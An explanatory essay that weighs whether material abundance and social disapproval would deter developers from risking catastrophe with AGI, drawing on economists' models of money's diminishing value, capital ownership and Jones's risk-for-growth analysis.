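# Money, Status and Power under Material Abundance, and Whether Social Sanctions Restrain Risky Development

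## The argument from abundance to restraint

If machines could make most goods for almost nothing, people would still compete for rank, power and the good opinion of others. Economists have discussed that prospect for about a century. Some people now infer from it that anyone who risked everyone's lives to create such abundance with a dangerous technology would gain little from the extra money and would lose the regard of the people they had endangered. Fear of that loss, on this argument, might hold them back. The argument applies above all to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people at that work. Some of the people building these systems say the work could end in human extinction.

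Suppose a developer is ready to launch such a system, which will probably make everyone rich but may kill everyone. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares this case to a taxi driver who, annoyed at a rising bridge, offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström writes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5, had, unlike the driver, asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people concerned. *Reckless development* here means building a technology while imposing a serious risk of catastrophe on people who have not agreed to it.

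The developer would share in the common gain by living in a rich world along with everyone else, and perhaps living much longer. She might also get a private fortune, fame, and a large say in what happens next. The argument from abundance to restraint concerns only these private rewards. A safer launch some years later would still bring her most of the common gain, unless she died before it happened. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that superintelligence might lead quickly to the end of biological ageing, so people who care a great deal about their own survival may want it soon. Cheap goods and public disapproval do little to weaken that motive.

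### The terms

*Abundance*, or post-scarcity, is a condition in which the material goods people ordinarily want cost almost nothing to make, though some things stay scarce. Tap water in a rich city is already close to this, so people leave the tap running while they brush their teeth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of its output would give every person alive $40,000 a year.

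*Marginal utility* is the extra benefit a person gets from one more unit of something. A first winter coat, for example, is much more useful than a tenth. Money seems to work similarly. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler uses a model in which going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, although the second step adds a thousand times as many dollars. He says most people would care far more about the first step than the model implies.

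The value of money falls because of *satiable preferences*, wants that a finite amount of resources can satisfy almost completely, such as thirst or the wish for a warm bedroom. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term *positional good* for something whose value to its owner depends instead on how it compares with what others have. A front-row seat, for example, is valuable because there are rows behind it, which is still true in a bigger theatre.

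*Status* is a person's rank in the eyes of a group, whether it rests on admiration or fear. A school's best-liked pupil has status, and so does the school bully. *Esteem* is the part of status that consists of others' good opinion, which nobody can extract by force, so the bully gets little of it. In *A Conversive Theory of Respect*, the philosopher Pettit makes a similar distinction between the esteem people give for success in science or sport and the deference that a Mafia boss might require.

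*Power* is the ability to make others act against their wishes, or to decide outcomes despite their opposition. A landlord who can evict a tenant has power over her even if she despises him.

A *social sanction* is a penalty that people impose without the help of the law, through criticism, shunning, boycott or refusal to work with someone. Even very light sanctions can change behaviour. *Brennan talks of esteem, not money* (Duke Chronicle, 2003) reports that the economist Geoffrey Brennan told an audience that 40 per cent of people washed their hands in a public restroom when they were alone, and 80 per cent did when someone else was present. He explained that people do not want others to think them dirty. But washing one's hands takes only a few seconds, and giving up a company to avoid disapproval is a much larger sacrifice.

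### The premises

The argument has no single standard statement. Economists of abundance, theorists of esteem and writers on AI risk each supply pieces of it, usually for purposes of their own. Put together, the pieces run as follows:

1. Abundance makes extra money worth little to its owner.
2. What stays scarce is position, power and the regard of other people.
3. People must give their regard freely; nobody can buy it or seize it.
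4. People would withhold it from someone who had gambled with their lives.
5. Developers foresee this, and they care.

Conclusion: the prospect of losing other people's regard deters developers from reckless development.

The claims about money and scarcity go back to John Maynard Keynes's essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Writing during a slump, Keynes predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher, and the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly over. He divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours' situation, and relative needs, which they feel only so far as satisfying them makes them superior to their neighbours. He thought the absolute needs might soon be met so fully that people would rather spend their energy on other things, but that the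 relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general level.

Keynes expected people to lose their regard for money-makers in an age of plenty. Some would go on chasing wealth blindly, but the rest of society would no longer have any obligation "to applaud and encourage them", and would come to see the love of money for its own sake as a kind of illness. This is a forecast that people will disapprove of greed, whereas the argument from abundance to restraint requires them to disapprove of recklessness. Keynes did not discuss dangerous inventions.

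Drexler applies the point about money to AI. If the resources that two parties might divide grow by half, each still has a strong reason to grab most of them. But if those resources grow a thousandfold, the difference between getting half and getting nine tenths looks small from where the parties now stand, and a grab also risks a ruinous conflict. Drexler is writing about rivals dividing a windfall, so applying his reasoning to a lone developer deciding whether to risk a catastrophe extends it. He also acknowledges that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic" for the argument.

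Bostrom and colleagues are more hopeful about power. They suggest that most people would much rather have certain control over one life, their own, than a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. If so, additional power, much like additional money, is worth less to people the more they already have. But they are describing typical individuals, and there is no strong reason to think the people who rise to the top of an AI company are typical in this respect.

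The premise that regard is "freely given" needs qualification. In *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, Brennan and Pettit (2000) argue that esteem is an evaluation, and that evaluations are involuntary. I cannot decide to think well of you because you paid me. If I offered to, you would know that you were buying only pleasant words. So "freely given" can only mean that nobody extracts esteem from the giver, since the giver does not choose whether to feel it. This helps the argument because a rich developer cannot buy real esteem, but weakens it because the public cannot withhold esteem as workers withhold labour. People can refuse to dine with the developer or work for her, but they cannot decide to stop admiring her.

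Brennan and Pettit also answer an old objection to social sanctions, that punishing people is a chore everyone would rather leave to someone else. On their account, people reward and punish one another simply by being present and noticing, which takes no effort. But people judge behavior by comparison. A careless dog-owner attracts a good deal of contempt where most owners clean up after their dogs, and much less where hardly anyone does. When every leading firm in an industry takes the same gamble, each is judged against a low baseline.

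There are signs of such a baseline. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes AI researchers casually comparing their estimates of the chance of doom, which are often in double digits. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Bridge engineers, by comparison, aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. A developer who mainly wants colleagues' approval may have little to fear, even if strangers are appalled.

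The essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* gives a moral reason why the strangers should be appalled. It describes an attacker who seizes and drugs a man in a dark alley and then performs laser surgery on his eyes. Even if the operation goes perfectly, the attacker has wronged him by taking away his choice. Bostrom and colleagues give a gentler example, a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but still bears her share of the risk. They conclude that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits. Such compensation could weaken the argument for restraint, however, because it may soften the resentment that is supposed to deter developers. The ethics of consent also does not settle whether people who have become rich and healthy would hold a grudge, which is a question of psychology.

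The premise about developers looks the shakiest of the five. The leaders of the main companies have spoken openly about extinction, so they do foresee the danger, but this does not mean they foresee disgrace. Häggström suggests four reasons why they carry on: they believe someone else will build the technology if they do not, they believe humanity is safer if their own company builds it before its rivals, they are confident that they can solve the safety problem in time, and they have short-term commercial incentives. Developers who act for the second reason expect people to thank them for making humanity safer.

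Suppose all five premises hold. The conclusion still depends on magnitudes. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, *G* the developer's personal gain if the launch goes well, *S* the social cost she then pays, and *L* what she loses if it goes badly, all measured against holding back. If she weighs only these, she launches when

(1 − *p*) × (*G* − *S*) > *p* × *L*

At a 10 per cent risk, she holds back only if *L* is more than nine times the net gain from success. Abundance shrinks the money part of *G* but leaves the power part about the same. Sanctions for risking people's lives raise *S*, but *S* counts only if the launch goes well, because a catastrophe would leave nobody to impose them.

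### Restraint then and restraint now

The argument depends on the claim that the prospect of social sanctions in an abundant world restrains people today, before abundance exists. Most of its premises support only a claim that is easily confused with this one, that social sanctions would work within an abundant world.

Inside an abundant world the case for sanctions is fairly good. A fortune would do little to console someone whom nobody wanted to know. The people doing the shunning would also give up less than they would now, since they would not depend on the developer for wages or for anything else they needed. (If she had turned her lead into power over them, they might depend on her a great deal, and the case would be much weaker.)

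Today almost none of this is in place. "The time for all this is not yet," Keynes wrote; for at least another hundred years people would have to go on treating avarice as a god, because only avarice could lead them out of economic necessity. On this account, society keeps honouring the pursuit of money until abundance arrives, and the developer makes her decision before then. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an engineer at a leading AI company can earn a six- to seven-figure salary and meet important people who look at him respectfully. But they think explanations from self-interest are overdone, and they put more weight on wishful thinking, habituation to risk, and a failure to believe in the danger at gut level. These causes also make deterrence difficult, because someone who does not feel that she is gambling with lives is unlikely to expect others to condemn her for it.

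Competition weakens the prospect further. In an interview, MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, the economist James Miller considers an investor who knows that an AGI project might destroy humanity. A self-interested investor, he says, considers only how much her own money would change the probability of that outcome. Usually it would change it very little, because someone else will fund the project or a rival will build the system. She bears the risk whether or not she invests, so she may as well share in the upside. In the inequality above, *L* is then close to zero. The economist Robin Hanson objects that Miller's scenario, in which one firm remakes the world overnight, is extreme and unlikely. But the reasoning about being replaceable holds at least as well in an industry of many firms.

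Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) shows how an ordinary, decent person can make the same choice. In her example, someone must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is the dangerous one. This person values the future of humanity a lot, but not ten times more than their career, which calling off the project would badly damage, so they deploy the model. The underlying problem, according to Grace, is that most of the harm from extinction falls on other people. A social sanction is one way to make the person deciding bear more of the consequences, but it must be large and certain enough to weigh against the immediate damage to their career.

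Making the prize less attractive may not be enough either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms in the model race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. If real firms behave this way, the race would continue even if abundance removed most of the personal value of winning.

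Social sanctions do not have to wait for abundance. Some critics of the AI companies already try to make the work shameful, but money still buys a great deal for the people they are trying to influence.

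## What money still buys when most goods are cheap

The argument that abundance leads to restraint assumes that abundance makes extra money worth little to its owner. That depends on what the owner wants the money for. People spend much of their money on consumption, such as food, clothes and haircuts. They also buy things that nobody can make more of, such as building land in the middle of a city. Some people, especially the rich, buy productive capital, meaning the factories, machines and software that make other things. Cheap production lowers the price of food and clothes, but it doesn't add land in the middle of the city, and it may make the machines far more useful to their owners.

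### Musk's forecast and its critics

Elon Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that money would be irrelevant by 2036. He reasons that people want money for goods and services, so nobody will need it once robots and AI make more of both than anyone could consume (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Some months earlier, he had described wages as "a database for labor allocation", which an economy without human workers could do without. He draws on Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines provide for everyone and money does not exist (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*).

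Musk's own plans for this future still include money. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he thinks governments should send people cheques, and he expects falling prices to be a bigger problem than rising ones. Cheques are useful only if there are things to buy, so a more plausible reading of the forecast is that people would stop worrying about the cost of ordinary goods, much as few people in rich countries now worry about the cost of salt.

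The investor Vinod Khosla replied that money would be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Khosla has warned for years that AI could let a small elite thrive while everyone else struggles, because it replaces human brainpower, whereas earlier inventions amplified it. If people lose their wages and governments do not make up the loss, many could be unable to afford even very cheap goods.

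Other critics doubt the timetable. The economist Ioana Marinescu agrees that work is heading toward full automation, but she told Rogelberg that robots are still expensive and highly specialised. People have been improving machines for two centuries, and each improvement tends to be harder than the last.

Fredrik N. G. Andersson, an economist at Lund University, has a more basic objection. Robots might build millions of homes, he says in Gudmundsson (2026), *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?*, but they cannot create unlimited land in central Stockholm. Not everyone who wants a beachfront plot or a Van Gogh can have one either. When there is not enough of something for everyone who wants to use it, somebody has to decide who gets it, and money is one way of deciding. A society could use queues, lotteries or officials instead, but then people would compete for places in the queue or connections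 to the officials.

Historical Materialism's *The Billionaire Who Did Away with Money* points out that Musk made his prediction when the interviewer asked how his companies would make a profit. Musk holds more than 80 per cent of the voting shares in SpaceX, and he told The Economist that this control is meant to ensure that the company gets to Mars, even if that reduces short-term profits. Free groceries would not give him this control over a company's goals.

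### Why prices remain

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, argues that scarcity will always exist, at least in the economist's sense. A good is scarce in this sense if its price is above zero, even if it is plentiful. A positive price means that using the good for one purpose leaves less of it for another. A hundred million dollars can help train the next AI system or relieve hunger in Africa, but not both. Growth makes such choices less painful but does not end them. The Daily Economy's *Even Elon's Techno-Utopia Won't Make Money Meaningless* adds that people want different things and care whether they get them now or later.

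Korinek also objects to the idea, popular in Silicon Valley, that AI will make everything cheap. Relative prices determine who gets what, and they cannot all fall at once. If a robot once cost as much as a small flat and now costs as much as a doormat, the flat now costs a great many robots instead of one.

To work out which prices would rise, Korinek asks which things people can make more of. In a farming economy the population could grow but the land could not, so land was valuable and most labourers earned just enough to live on. In the industrial economy machines multiplied much faster than workers, and wages rose many times over. After AGI, and with robots to match, machines could do any work that people can do:

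*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings, *L* is human labour, and *M* is the stock of machines that can do human work. Because *L* and *M* are added together, one more machine raises output as much as one more worker. As factories make more machines, wages fall.

Things that nobody can reproduce, such as a view of Central Park, then become relatively more valuable. Korinek lists land, energy, raw materials and original works of art such as the *Mona Lisa*. He also includes patented inventions, although these are scarce only because the law lets their owners stop others from using them. Some of these limits may ease. High land prices led people to build skyscrapers, and nuclear fusion might make energy much cheaper. An advanced Nvidia chip cost about $60,000 when Korinek was writing, but he was certain that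 the same computing power would cost far less within a few years.

### A household budget

Suppose a household spends $60,000 a year, with $48,000 going to manufactured goods and services, including the building it lives in, and $12,000 to the land under that building. The price of goods and services then falls by 99 per cent, while the price of land and the household's income stay the same.

If the household keeps buying exactly what it bought before, the goods cost $480 and the land still costs $12,000. The same land has gone from a fifth of the household's spending to 96 per cent. The household also has $47,520 left over. How much an extra dollar would help depends on what the household wants to do with that money.

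Suppose first that the household's appetite for goods has no limit, and that each doubling of goods or of land always adds the same benefit. It will then keep spending 80 per cent of its income on goods and 20 per cent on land. It gets a hundred times as many goods, so each additional item is worth a hundredth as much to it as before. But a dollar buys a hundred times as many items, so an extra dollar is worth exactly as much to the household as it was before prices fell.

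Now suppose that it wants no more than twice as many goods as it used to have. These cost $960, and it spends the remaining $59,040 on land. It gets nearly five times as much land as before, so another dollar's worth of land adds only about a fifth as much benefit.

| | Spent on goods | Spent on land | Land's share | Value of an extra dollar (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price fall | $48,000 | $12,000 | 20% | 1 |
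| After, with unlimited appetite for goods | $48,000 | $12,000 | 20% | 1 |
| After, if twice as many goods are enough | $960 | $59,040 | 98% | about 0.2 |

Cheap goods make money less valuable only if people run out of things they want to buy, and even then money keeps some of its value as long as it can buy something scarce. How quickly the value of extra wealth falls, and whether the logarithmic model is right, are separate questions.

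The example also assumes that the household can buy more land without raising the price. If every household in a city tries to buy more, the price rises until each is paying $59,040 for the plot it already had. They all have twice as many goods as before, but the landlords collect most of the money they saved. Another $1,000 would let one household outbid its neighbours for about 1.7 per cent more land, but if every household received the same amount, rents would rise and none would get more land.

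A household that has lost its wages is worse off. If it gets a government cheque for $4,800 a year, it can afford ten times as many goods and services as before, but it cannot pay for the land under its home even at the old price. It would have to move somewhere cheaper. Politicians who promise a high income in an automated economy would therefore need to say what that income will buy and where.

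But land may not become so expensive everywhere. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note that the median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana at about $920 an acre. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from being close to other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less after automation. The very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but they will have no interest in ordinary family homes around Kansas City. Natural resources now earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and that share shows little sign of rising, though Trammell and Patel think it could eventually approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories covered the planet.

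The blogger Scott Alexander expects land on Earth to "balloon in value", along with authentic art and artefacts. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he reasons that if humanity spreads through space and grows enormously, many more people will want things that exist only on Earth. Pasture could still be cheap for a long time before then. Over the next few decades, a fortune would probably buy a developer a better address, and perhaps a beach, but she wouldn't need a fortune to have a large garden.

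### Capital that replaces workers

L Rudolf, who writes about AI and its effects on society, argues that capital will matter more after AGI than it does now. He does not think that people would necessarily lack material comfort. He calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 per cent of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to double sixteen times for the gifts to provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. That would not take long in an economy that doubled every few months.

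Rudolf is more concerned with what money can get done. At the moment it is surprisingly bad at buying results, because results often depend on a few talented people. Investors find it hard to tell who they are, and many of them care about something other than pay. A great mathematician may love elegant proofs and have no wish to spend her life checking routine software. Rudolf gives the example of Blue Origin, the rocket company that Jeff Bezos founded two years before Musk founded SpaceX. Bezos had billions of dollars to put into it, but SpaceX left it far behind. (One reader disputes Rudolf's further claim that Blue Origin had the better funding for most of its history.)

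AI that could replace human workers would remove most of these difficulties. Once an AI system had proved to be a brilliant researcher, anyone who could pay for the computers could run thousands of copies of it. The copies would be cheaper than people and would work on whatever their owner chose. Someone with enough money could turn that money directly into discoveries or new companies, without persuading anyone to join. Most people could no longer bargain with their labour, and clever newcomers would find it much harder to overtake people who were already rich. Governments would also have less reason to look after their citizens, because they would no longer need educated workers to be powerful.

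Replacing engineers with AI could also weaken social sanctions. A company that depends on scarce engineers has to care whether they approve of what it is doing, because they can leave. If it can run copies of an AI engineer instead, their disapproval does it much less harm. Even if AI eventually makes money unimportant, it could first free its owners from needing one of the main groups of people who can refuse to help them.

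Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied that when he and others say money will not matter after AGI, they mean that it is a bad idea to save money now to spend then, not that the economy will have no money. The savings might not survive the transition, because humans might lose control of the AI, there might be a war, or the people in control might distribute wealth on some new basis, such as whom they favour.

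Kokotajlo thinks that even if people kept all their money, it would do them less good. He concludes that a planet might cost what a house costs today, but would add less to its owner's personal comfort than a house does now. Moving from a cheap flat to a nice house makes a large difference, while someone who already had half a planet, with superintelligent servants on it, would gain little from the other half.

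One participant in the exchange objected that the extra money might buy a longer life, and Kokotajlo accepted that this could make a difference. If a person values each additional year about as much as the last, and if the length of her life depends on her wealth rather than on a right everyone has, then a whole planet could be worth almost twice as much to her as half of one. Another participant expected the rich to buy greater intelligence, energy and willpower. Billionaires can buy little of these today at any price, so their running out of useful ways to spend money now is weak evidence that the rich would run out later.

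Kokotajlo treats money for influence separately. Someone who cared about how society was organised, or what people did with other galaxies, could still use money after AGI. But she would be competing with everyone else who had kept their money, whose combined wealth he puts at roughly a hundred trillion dollars. Only billions now go towards influencing how companies develop AI, so he thinks she should spend her money on that while it still makes a difference. One person replied that most of the hundred trillion would not be used to compete with her, since people give less than 3 per cent of their income to broadly altruistic causes, but still roughly estimated that giving to AI safety now would do about a hundred times as much good as saving.

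Kokotajlo and Rudolf were largely answering different questions, so both could be right. Kokotajlo asked whether an individual should save for a future after AGI, and Rudolf asked who would have influence in that future. Owning a second planet might add almost nothing to a person's comfort, even if the machines on it had a large effect on other people's lives.

Rudolf later said that he was not really interested in whether people should save, and that it had probably been misleading to open his essay with the phrase about money not mattering. In a note added to the essay, he complained that many readers took "capital" to mean only money, or thought he was mainly worried about inequality between people. His central point was that as machines replace human labour, society has less reason to care about humans, and existing powers become more effective and harder to dislodge.

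The premise that abundance makes extra money worth little therefore holds much better for some developers than for others. A developer who wants a comfortable life has little to gain from a second fortune, but one who wants to decide what gets built, or how others live, might find each additional billion more useful than it would be today.

### Who would own the machines

Trammell and Patel ask how income would be distributed if labour earned very little. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to keep growing until something like a large war interrupts it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated hammers, each hammer earned them less, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third, while the workers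 who could use the hammers became more valuable.

Once machines no longer need workers, their owners can keep adding more of them without the return falling as quickly as it does now. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically been between 20 and 40 per cent. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise towards 100 per cent after full automation, so people's income would depend almost entirely on what they own.

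Ownership is already very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the public shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gets the same and 1 if one person gets everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that it might reach about 0.95 after automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The rich would probably save more of their income and earn higher returns, so the gap would keep widening. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to give local workers better machines and methods.

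Trammell and Patel see a steep worldwide tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent this. It would be hard to enforce because investors can move their money. An investor might start with equal amounts in two countries and put all her new investment in the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, she will have twice as much there as in the other country after about a decade. If it earns 100 per cent, this will take no more than a year. Owners cannot move land abroad, but a tax on land and other natural resources could not raise more than those resources earn.

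The economist Brian Albrecht replies in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a rise in capital's share is very different from its reaching 100 per cent. For labour's share to vanish, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, as they are in Korinek's equation, or capital must keep growing for ever and stay profitable however much of it there is. Albrecht thinks both conditions are extreme. If land or energy stays scarce, each new machine will eventually add less than the one before.

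Rapid progress also makes existing machines obsolete. Investors will keep buying chips that lose much of their value every year only if the chips earn enough to cover that loss. Capital's share of income might therefore level off at 60 or 70 per cent. In that case a heavy tax on capital would lower wages, because workers would have fewer machines to work with.

Albrecht's objection matters a lot for tax policy, but less for what a developer has to gain. Even if capital received 70 per cent of all income, a large stake in a successful AI company would still be worth far more than an ordinary salary. It would also give its owner a say over machines that did much of the world's work.

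Alexander is less sure that extreme inequality would last. Voters who accept large fortunes today because they think capitalism needs them for growth might be less patient with "immortal unemployed plutocrats", and he thinks democratic governments would quite likely tax those fortunes away. He also doubts that being on the losing side would be so bad. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he notes that Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth. If the heads of AI companies ended up owning galaxies, giving on that scale might leave everyone else with a terraformed moon at worst. He thinks it would be a waste to spend the last years before AGI trying to get a moon 20 per cent bigger than other people's. But this reassurance depends on the generosity of people whom nobody else might be able to compel.

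All of these forecasts assume that today's property rights would survive. *On Owning Galaxies* says the idea that people will be able to trade their OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies shows "a huge lack of imagination for the future". One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay argues that AI systems would probably end up owning most capital, because they would understand new kinds of investment better than any human could. If that is right, a developer who takes a terrible risk to get rich may end up with worthless shares even if everyone survives.

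## How fast extra wealth loses value, and what risks it would justify

In the household example, cheap goods cut the value of an extra dollar to about a fifth of what it was. But a developer deciding whether to gamble with everyone's lives needs to know how much better a vastly richer life would be than her current one. Economists answer such questions with a utility function, a formula that turns a person's wealth into a number for how well off she is, and the answer depends heavily on which formula they choose.

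Let *x* be a person's wealth as a multiple of what she has today. Logarithmic utility is *u* = ln *x*. Every doubling of wealth adds 0.69 to utility, so each extra unit of wealth adds less than the one before, but utility has no upper limit.

A bounded alternative is *u* = 1 − 1/*x*, where *x* is her wealth as a multiple of what she has today. Her utility is 0 at today's wealth, 0.5 at twice that, 0.9 at ten times and 0.999 at a thousand times. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, so becoming ten times richer gives her nine tenths of all the utility she could gain from more money.

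Each time wealth doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value on the logarithmic curve and three quarters on the bounded one. Economists measure this rate of decline with γ (gamma), which is 1 for the logarithmic curve and 2 for the bounded one. Every curve with γ above 1 has a ceiling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take 1.5 as a central estimate from research on the wider economy. But such estimates come from people with ordinary amounts of money, and nobody has observed people choosing between being a thousand and two thousand times richer.

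### A larger pie and the motive to grab

Drexler argues that when resources grow a thousandfold, there is little point in fighting over the shares. In a 2018 talk in London, he described how well everyone could do even if the ranking of rich and poor stayed the same. Billionaires would build starships, and the world's poor would have orbital spacecraft.

Drexler makes the case with diagrams, but a small game puts numbers on it. Two actors each hold 0.5 units of resources, and the total is about to grow from 1 to *Q*. They can share equally, or one of them can try to take 90 per cent. If the grab fails, the conflict uses up all the growth and the grabber is back at 0.5. With *f* as the chance of failure, the grab pays when

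(1 − *f*) × *u*(0.9*Q*) + *f* × *u*(0.5) > *u*(0.5*Q*)

Suppose the total grows to 1.5. Sharing takes each actor from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of ln 1.5, or 0.41, in logarithmic utility. A successful grab takes the grabber to 1.35, a gain of ln 2.7, or 0.99. Grabbing therefore has the higher expected utility if its chance of success is above 41 per cent. If the total grows to 1,000 instead, sharing gains 6.91 and a successful grab 7.50, so the grabber needs at least a 92 per cent chance of success.

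| Total grows from 1 to | Grab pays if chance of failure is below (logarithmic) | Grab pays if chance of failure is below (bounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59% | 47% |
| 10 | 20% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 0.04% |

On the bounded curve, with a thousandfold growth in prospect, an actor would rather share than run a 1 in 2,000 risk of failing.

Drexler concedes a weakness in a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Going from 50 to 90 per cent of the total multiplies a person's holdings by 1.8. On the logarithmic curve this adds ln 1.8, or 0.59, so the reward for greed is as large in a rich world as in a poor one. It looks small only beside the 6.91 that sharing brings. Drexler replies that people judge from their present position and in effect face a single decision about one very large jump. He accepts that a series of smaller decisions would be different.

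The result also depends heavily on how much the grabber loses if she fails. Suppose that failure leaves her with 40 per cent of the new total instead of sending her back to 0.5. On the logarithmic curve, the grab is then worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is below 72 per cent, whether the total grows to 1.5 or to 1,000. On the bounded curve the figure is 64 per cent, again at every scale. So growth deters greed only when a failed grab would put the growth at risk. Drexler has such conflicts in mind, and mentions global destruction as a possible result. A company that quietly lobbied for a larger share would risk much less than the growth, while a developer who launched a dangerous AI system would risk more, since failure would also take away what she already had.

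*When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) is about the series of smaller decisions that Drexler sets aside. In its model, two players own shares of a pie. Each round, each player either adds a fixed amount to the pie or tries to take a fixed share of it from the other. If both try to take, they block each other and nothing changes.

Suppose the players each own half of the pie, and in each round a player can either add 1 unit to it or grab a sixteenth of it. If the pie is 3 units and one player expects the other to add, she gets half of 5, which is 2.5, by adding too. Grabbing gets her nine sixteenths of 4, which is 2.25, so she does better to add. When the pie has reached 10 units, adding gets her half of 12, which is 6, while grabbing gets her nine sixteenths of 11, or about 6.2. Once the pie is bigger than 7 units, both players grab, they block each other, and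 the pie stops growing.

Patient players do no better, even though they have years of future growth to lose. A contribution always adds the same amount, while a sixteenth of the pie is worth more as the pie grows, so cooperation must break down once the pie reaches some size. In the round before that, players who know this have no future cooperation to protect, so they consider only their immediate gain. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

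Delgado-Vega and Lee find something similar in real organisations. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, an American civil rights group, fell into serious internal conflict after an influx of resources from the Kennedy administration in 1961. Cigarette companies advertised mostly to attract new smokers while their market was growing rapidly, between 1914 and 1940, but by the 1960s they were trying to win one another's customers. Growth is not the only possible explanation in either case.

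The players in this model value every unit of the pie equally. Diminishing returns would not change their choice within a round, because neither option involves chance and the one that yields more pie would still yield more utility. The pie can keep growing if each contribution enlarges it by a high enough percentage, if fighting destroys enough of it, or if tighter rules make grabbing much harder as it grows. AI might well bring percentage growth that high, and a war over AI would certainly be destructive. But where growth is gradual and grabbing is easy, a larger pie gives people more reason to fight over it.

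### Risking death for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. A planner in the model decides by adding up everyone's welfare. In the simplest version, everyone is alike and they all prosper or die together, so the planner should accept the same risk as any one person who cares only about herself.

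Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, and that each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He made up the 1 per cent figure for illustration. Death has a utility of zero in the model, so he also has to assign a value to being alive. Economists often put the value of saving the life of a 40-year-old American, who might live another 40 years, at around $10 million. That makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000.

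With 10 per cent annual growth and a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, using the AI for longer is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for additional goods. On the logarithmic curve, consumption has to rise 55-fold before the planner stops, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent, and the total risk is 4 per cent. With γ at 3, the total risk is about 2 per cent. If the AI carries a 2 per cent risk each year instead of 1 per cent, the planner never turns it on under any of the three curves.

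Jones's formula for γ = 2 is 7 − 1/*x*, where *x* is now consumption as a multiple of today's American average. This is the bounded curve from earlier with 6 added, so that an average life today is worth 6 and death is worth 0. Unlimited wealth would raise the value of life to 7, only a sixth more than today. Someone who would otherwise stay at today's standard of living for ever should therefore accept at most a one in seven chance of death in exchange for unlimited wealth. Jones's figure is about half that, 7 per cent, because ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would bring part of the same gain without the risk.

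He also notes that poor people would accept larger gambles than rich people. The table applies the two formulas to people with different starting points to show how much this depends on the curve. It gives the highest risk of death worth taking for a thousandfold rise in consumption, if the alternative is no change.

| Consumption now | Bounded (γ = 2) | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Half the American average | 29% | 57% |
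| The average | 14% | 54% |
| 100 times the average | 0.14% | 39% |

Offered a thousand times her present consumption, a rich executive would accept a 1 in 3 chance of death if her wants follow the logarithmic curve, but would refuse a 1 in 500 chance if they follow the bounded curve. The argument that abundance leads to restraint depends on something like the bounded curve, and it is much stronger for developers who are already rich. Jones finds the logarithmic results unappealing. On that curve, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

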